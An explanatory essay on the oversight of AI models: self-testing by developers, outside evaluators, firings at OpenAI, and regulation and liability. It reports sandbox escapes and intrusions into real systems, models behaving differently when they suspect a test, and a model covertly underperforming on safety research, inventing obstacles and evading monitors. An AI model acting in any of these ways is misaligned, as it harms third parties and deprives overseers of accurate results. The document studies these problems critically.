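AI companies sell protection for other people's software, but they also have to guard against their own models. Those models might help a customer make a weapon, or take harmful actions nobody asked for, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face. The company that trains a model supplies nearly all of the refusal training, filters and monitors meant to prevent this, and nearly all of the tests of whether they work. It also writes the rules on when a model is too dangerous to release, and decides whether a particular model passes.

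Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets thresholds for what a model can do, such as help make biological weapons, above which it needs stronger protection. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists changes to two of these thresholds, one for AI that automates AI research and one for new biological and chemical weapons. A company has good reasons to revise its rules when the technology moves this fast, but no regulator had to agree to the changes.

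A company can be stricter than the law, as Anthropic was when it held back Mythos Preview in April. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how staff using a new model on long tasks saw failures that the company's pre-release tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and monitoring based on what it had learned, and restored limited access after deciding on its own that the fixes were good enough.

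### The release of Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. They are the same underlying model (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), but Fable is the public version and has stronger safeguards. Anthropic published a system card with the models, a long document in which it reports its own tests and some by outsiders.

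Anthropic had teams work with the model on two biology research exercises. Graders estimated that reproducing the results without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. But no submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached the next biological threshold. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed but asked what higher number would have changed the conclusion.

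Anthropic rated the risk that Claude Mythos 5.2 would behave unsafely in high-stakes settings as low. One piece of evidence came from a test in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off computer environment. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that the model used files or passwords from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5, released in June.

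In June, Anthropic rated the risk "very low" in the system card for Mythos 5, after correcting a summary that had mistakenly called it "low" (Anthropic, 2026). In September, it raised the risk rating to "low" for Mythos 5.1 because models had broken into real systems during security tests. So Anthropic does adjust its rating in response to bad results, but nobody outside the company can calculate these verbal ratings from the test results.

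Mythos 5.2 also suspected more often than other recent Claude models that it was being tested. Anthropic has tools that partly read a model's internal activity. In 43% of transcripts from an automated audit, these tools indicated that Mythos 5.2 was treating the situation as a test and that this had shaped one of its choices. The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1, according to the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). When the UK government's testers examined a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, it considered that it might be in an alignment test in 96% of cases, according to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

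Suppose a model would misbehave in 2% of real situations but never when it suspects a test. If it suspects 43% of its tests, testers will measure a rate of about 1.1%. If it suspects 96% of them, they will measure 0.08%, a twenty-fifth of the true rate. This example is close to the worst case. A model may notice a test and still behave as it otherwise would, which is what Anthropic's written principles ask of Claude. The LessWrong post mainly criticises the system card for giving little idea of how much suspecting a test changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Anthropic acknowledges that such suspicion makes real-world behaviour harder to predict.

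### What the outside testers did

Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), an American nonprofit, tested an early version of Mythos 5.2. Its observations date from 23 September, almost seven weeks before the model's release (METR, 2026). METR staff used the model remotely, as a customer would, and Anthropic answered a questionnaire and made a researcher available for interview. METR judged the model substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

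Anthropic gave METR ten business days of access for each of two other evaluations, of Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, and METR published the results in September. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic also supplied the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, so much of the evidence came from the company whose model METR was judging. METR was not paid. It drafted a summary, which Anthropic could review and edit, and then signed off on the final version.

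METR's agreement covers only how far a model might speed up AI research. In its report on Opus 5.5, METR wrote that it had not set out to verify compliance with Anthropic's thresholds or to assess whether the model had particular alignment properties. METR did not endorse the company's risk rating, though a reader who sees its name in a system card might assume it did.

A few days before the Mythos 5.2 release, METR published a separate assessment based on much more internal information. According to Mowshowitz, METR estimated that AI was making Anthropic's research about 1.9 times as fast, and possibly up to three times as fast. Mowshowitz argued that Anthropic should therefore have treated its threshold for AI-accelerated research as crossed, but Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed it. Reasonable people can disagree about where the threshold lies, but Anthropic was interpreting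 a threshold that, if crossed, would have required it to add protections.

### Who the testers are and what they can do

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the British government's science and technology department, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the Commerce Department. AISI's October post on best practice mentions an American body called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which may be a new name for CAISI.

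| Tester | Who pays | How it gets access | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | British taxpayers | Voluntary agreements with companies | None |
| CAISI | American taxpayers | Voluntary agreements with companies | None of its own |
| METR | Donors | Unpaid agreements; companies supply free use of models | None |

METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon among the companies it has worked with. Free use of a model is worth a lot to a small nonprofit like METR, and a company could decline to renew it after an unwelcome report. Government testers depend on the companies for models but not for money. UK AISI publishes results under its own name, as in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

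That dependence became visible in September 2026, when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to UK AISI. It was the first time the company had left the institute out, although similar American organisations got access, according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026). UK AISI tested OpenAI's Astra that same week, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026). Anthropic said it was coordinating with the US government to widen access to the model, and UK AISI was testing the company's models again by the time of Mythos 5.2. Even so, a government institute widely seen as a world leader in its field could not require Anthropic to give it access.

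UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) describes the institute as "not seeking to mandate requirements" for developers. This may be why companies remain willing to share unreleased models.

A government can still stop a model by other means. In June, after Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had been released, the United States imposed export controls on them because the Commerce Department was concerned that people could get around their safeguards. The controls, which officials later lifted, in effect barred foreign users. An export ban is a crude safety tool, since it does nothing about misuse at home.

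Preparing for an outside review led Anthropic to a case that its own search had missed. In July the company searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, its staff noticed a set that the search had skipped and found a fourth case in it, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

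Testers can also cause harm. UK AISI gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access on and the model's usual security safeguards off. In 9 of the 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). UK AISI reported the incident in August and paused its riskiest security tests. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the changes it made before resuming most of its testing around 1 October, including live monitoring and tighter control of internet access.

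Models are also becoming too capable for the tests to measure precisely. METR measures a model by the length of the tasks it completes half the time, counted in human working time. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that METR estimated at least 16 hours for Mythos Preview, with a plausible range from 8.5 to 55 hours. A range that wide makes it hard to say whether a model has crossed a threshold. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warned in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), that such abilities were getting harder to measure.

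### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Testers also need information from the company's staff. METR's 2025 evaluation of GPT-5 relied partly on OpenAI's answers to a checklist, and those answers made METR more confident that its results were not misleading, according to the group's *Progress Report* (2025).

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reported both sides. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

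The researchers dispute that account and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety inside the company.

Both accounts could be partly true. Someone whose job includes briefing an outside tester can still share material the company is entitled to protect, such as details that would help an attacker. A company can also write confidentiality rules so broad that any frank conversation with a tester breaks them. Telling what happened here would require a record of what the three shared and what OpenAI had cleared them to share, and the public statements don't include one.

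An OpenAI researcher who has seen three colleagues lose their jobs in a dispute involving METR has a reason to tell METR less, whoever is right. In the first section's inequality, this lowers π, the chance that somebody exposes a defence that doesn't work.

California's SB 53, discussed below, bars developers of frontier models from punishing safety staff for reporting a serious danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a colleague with the power to deal with it. The list of recipients does not include nonprofit testers such as METR.

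### When the hazard does the safety research

AI models, unlike drugs such as dabigatran, can help develop safeguards against the hazards they pose. They now do a growing share of AI safety research, write code for the tests, and monitor other models.

OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra did worse on coding tasks framed as safety research than on matched tasks framed as capabilities research, which aims to make models more able. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items under the safety framing and about 16% under the capabilities framing. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap. OpenAI ran the test after staff saw Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles in safety research without telling anyone.

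To get 160 finished items, a team has to assign the model 1,000 when the work looks like capabilities research and 1,600 when it looks like safety research. A company that knows about this gap can pay for the extra attempts. The more serious danger is that researchers believe a false result. Suppose a team has the model try out 20 ways of catching a deceptive AI, five of which would work. If the model secretly spoils the trials of two of those five, the team abandons them and has no reason to look again.

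The gap was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work. OpenAI says an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors. That makes the motive look less sinister, but the results are no more reliable, because a researcher can't work around a failure that looks genuine as they could a refusal. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, but the company did not find the exact cause.

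UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* warns that if models misbehave while doing safety research, later models could be less safe in ways that are hard to detect. In the spring, Souly, Kirk and colleagues had tested four models in a simulated AI company (*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, 2026). They found no confirmed sabotage, but two Claude models often openly refused safety-related tasks. Astra's behaviour is harder to catch with that kind of test because it looked like ordinary failure.

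OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the result. Outsiders can repeat the comparison on the public model, but only OpenAI could see the gap grow during training. The finding also weakens some other companies' evidence. For example, Anthropic's August risk report includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. A model's review may be useful, but a favorable one is weak evidence that the model is safe.

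Monitoring by a second model also depends on following what the first one is doing, often by reading its written reasoning. In UK AISI's pre-release tests, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected (*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026).

### Testing without an invitation

Researchers who have no agreement with the companies can review what they publish. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares how transparent and verifiable the system cards from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are. Researchers can notice a missing number this way, but they can't find a flaw in the model that the company never looked for.

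Researchers can also buy access like any customer, though the terms of service limit what they may do, as seed licences limited research on Bt corn. OpenAI's terms forbid customers to bypass its safety measures, but researchers have to try to bypass those measures to test them. A company can sue a researcher who does this or suspend their account.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposed that AI companies offer a legal safe harbour, which is a promise not to sue people who test their models in good faith and report what they find responsibly, and a technical safe harbour, which is a promise not to suspend those people's accounts. Several companies already protected people who reported ordinary security bugs, but that protection often did not cover research on harmful outputs. Hundreds of researchers and others signed an open letter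 supporting the proposal.

In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting AI safety research from the law against breaking digital locks, partly because the obstacles researchers described came mostly from the companies' control of their own services. That left the companies largely free to decide whether to allow such research.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Longpre and colleagues, borrows from the way security researchers report software vulnerabilities. It proposes a standard form for reporting flaws in AI models, company programmes that accept all kinds of flaws and protect those who report them, and a central body to pass reports on. The central body matters because a trick that gets past one model's safeguards often works on others, so a report to one company may leave the rest exposed. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs bug-reporting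 programmes for other companies, published a standard promise of protection for good-faith AI testing that companies can choose to adopt.

Companies have reason to be cautious, because an attacker can claim to be a researcher. Identity checks like those in the trusted access schemes could address much of this concern. But a company that vets the people who test its models can turn away its critics, so the 2024 proposal would let universities or other independent bodies vet applicants.

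### What a failure costs

The European Union has the strongest rules. Its AI Act makes developers of the most capable general-purpose models assess and reduce serious risks, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce those duties in August 2026. A company can sign a code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that it complies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta refused.

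Among the main rules, only the code calls for independent testing. Companies that sign it agree to have qualified outside evaluators examine models with serious risks, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has searched for evaluators and found none. The evaluators can't veto a release, but the Commission can test a model itself and order the company to restrict or withdraw it in the EU.

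| Rule | In force | Requires an independent test | Requires disclosure | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with code of practice | Enforceable since August 2026 | Yes under the code, with exceptions | Mostly to the Commission | 3% of worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | No | Public safety plan, report on each new model, serious incidents to the state | $1 million per violation |
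| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | No | Public safety plan, serious incidents to the state within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

SB 53 requires large developers to state how far outside evaluators took part in assessing a model, but a developer can comply by truthfully reporting that none did. The law also prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, so a company that builds an equally dangerous model with less computing could fall outside it.

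Suppose skipping a month of testing would break the rules in both California and the EU, and the month's delay would cost the company $100 million. California's maximum fine for one violation would be too small to make the company wait, even if the state were certain to catch it. For a company with $30 billion in yearly sales, the maximum EU fine is $900 million, so a chance of the full fine above about 11% would be enough to make it wait.

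In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, which adds to the doubt about how long those laws will last. Federal agencies have pressured the companies mostly through existing powers, such as the export controls in June.

The Federal Trade Commission is using its power over unfair and deceptive business practices to investigate AI companies. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, and it reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News (2026) in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Axios reported that the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives later that month, and that Anthropic said the inquiry could lead to significant costs and changes in how it designs its models. A law against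 deception encourages a company to keep its safety promises, but also to make fewer of them. Disclosure laws like California's help because they stop a company from protecting itself by publishing nothing.

Most lawsuits so far concern harm to chatbot users. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida had refused to dismiss a similar case against the chatbot company Character.AI, allowing claims that treated its app as a defective product to proceed. The parties in that case agreed to settle in January 2026.

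A bystander, such as a hospital that attackers hacked with an AI model's help, would have a harder case because it would have to show which company's model they used, much as Bader Farms had to show who was responsible for the dicamba that reached its peaches. AI companies often keep records of how customers use their models, and a court could order them to produce those records, but they won't help if the attackers ran an open-weight model on their own machines.

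Insurance could make companies test more carefully, since an insurer that must pay for a failure has a reason to inspect the product first. But in November 2025 the Financial Times reported that several large insurers had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from ordinary business policies. A month earlier it had reported that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though one source disputed the figure. Anthropic had by then agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion for copying their books, five times OpenAI's reported cover.
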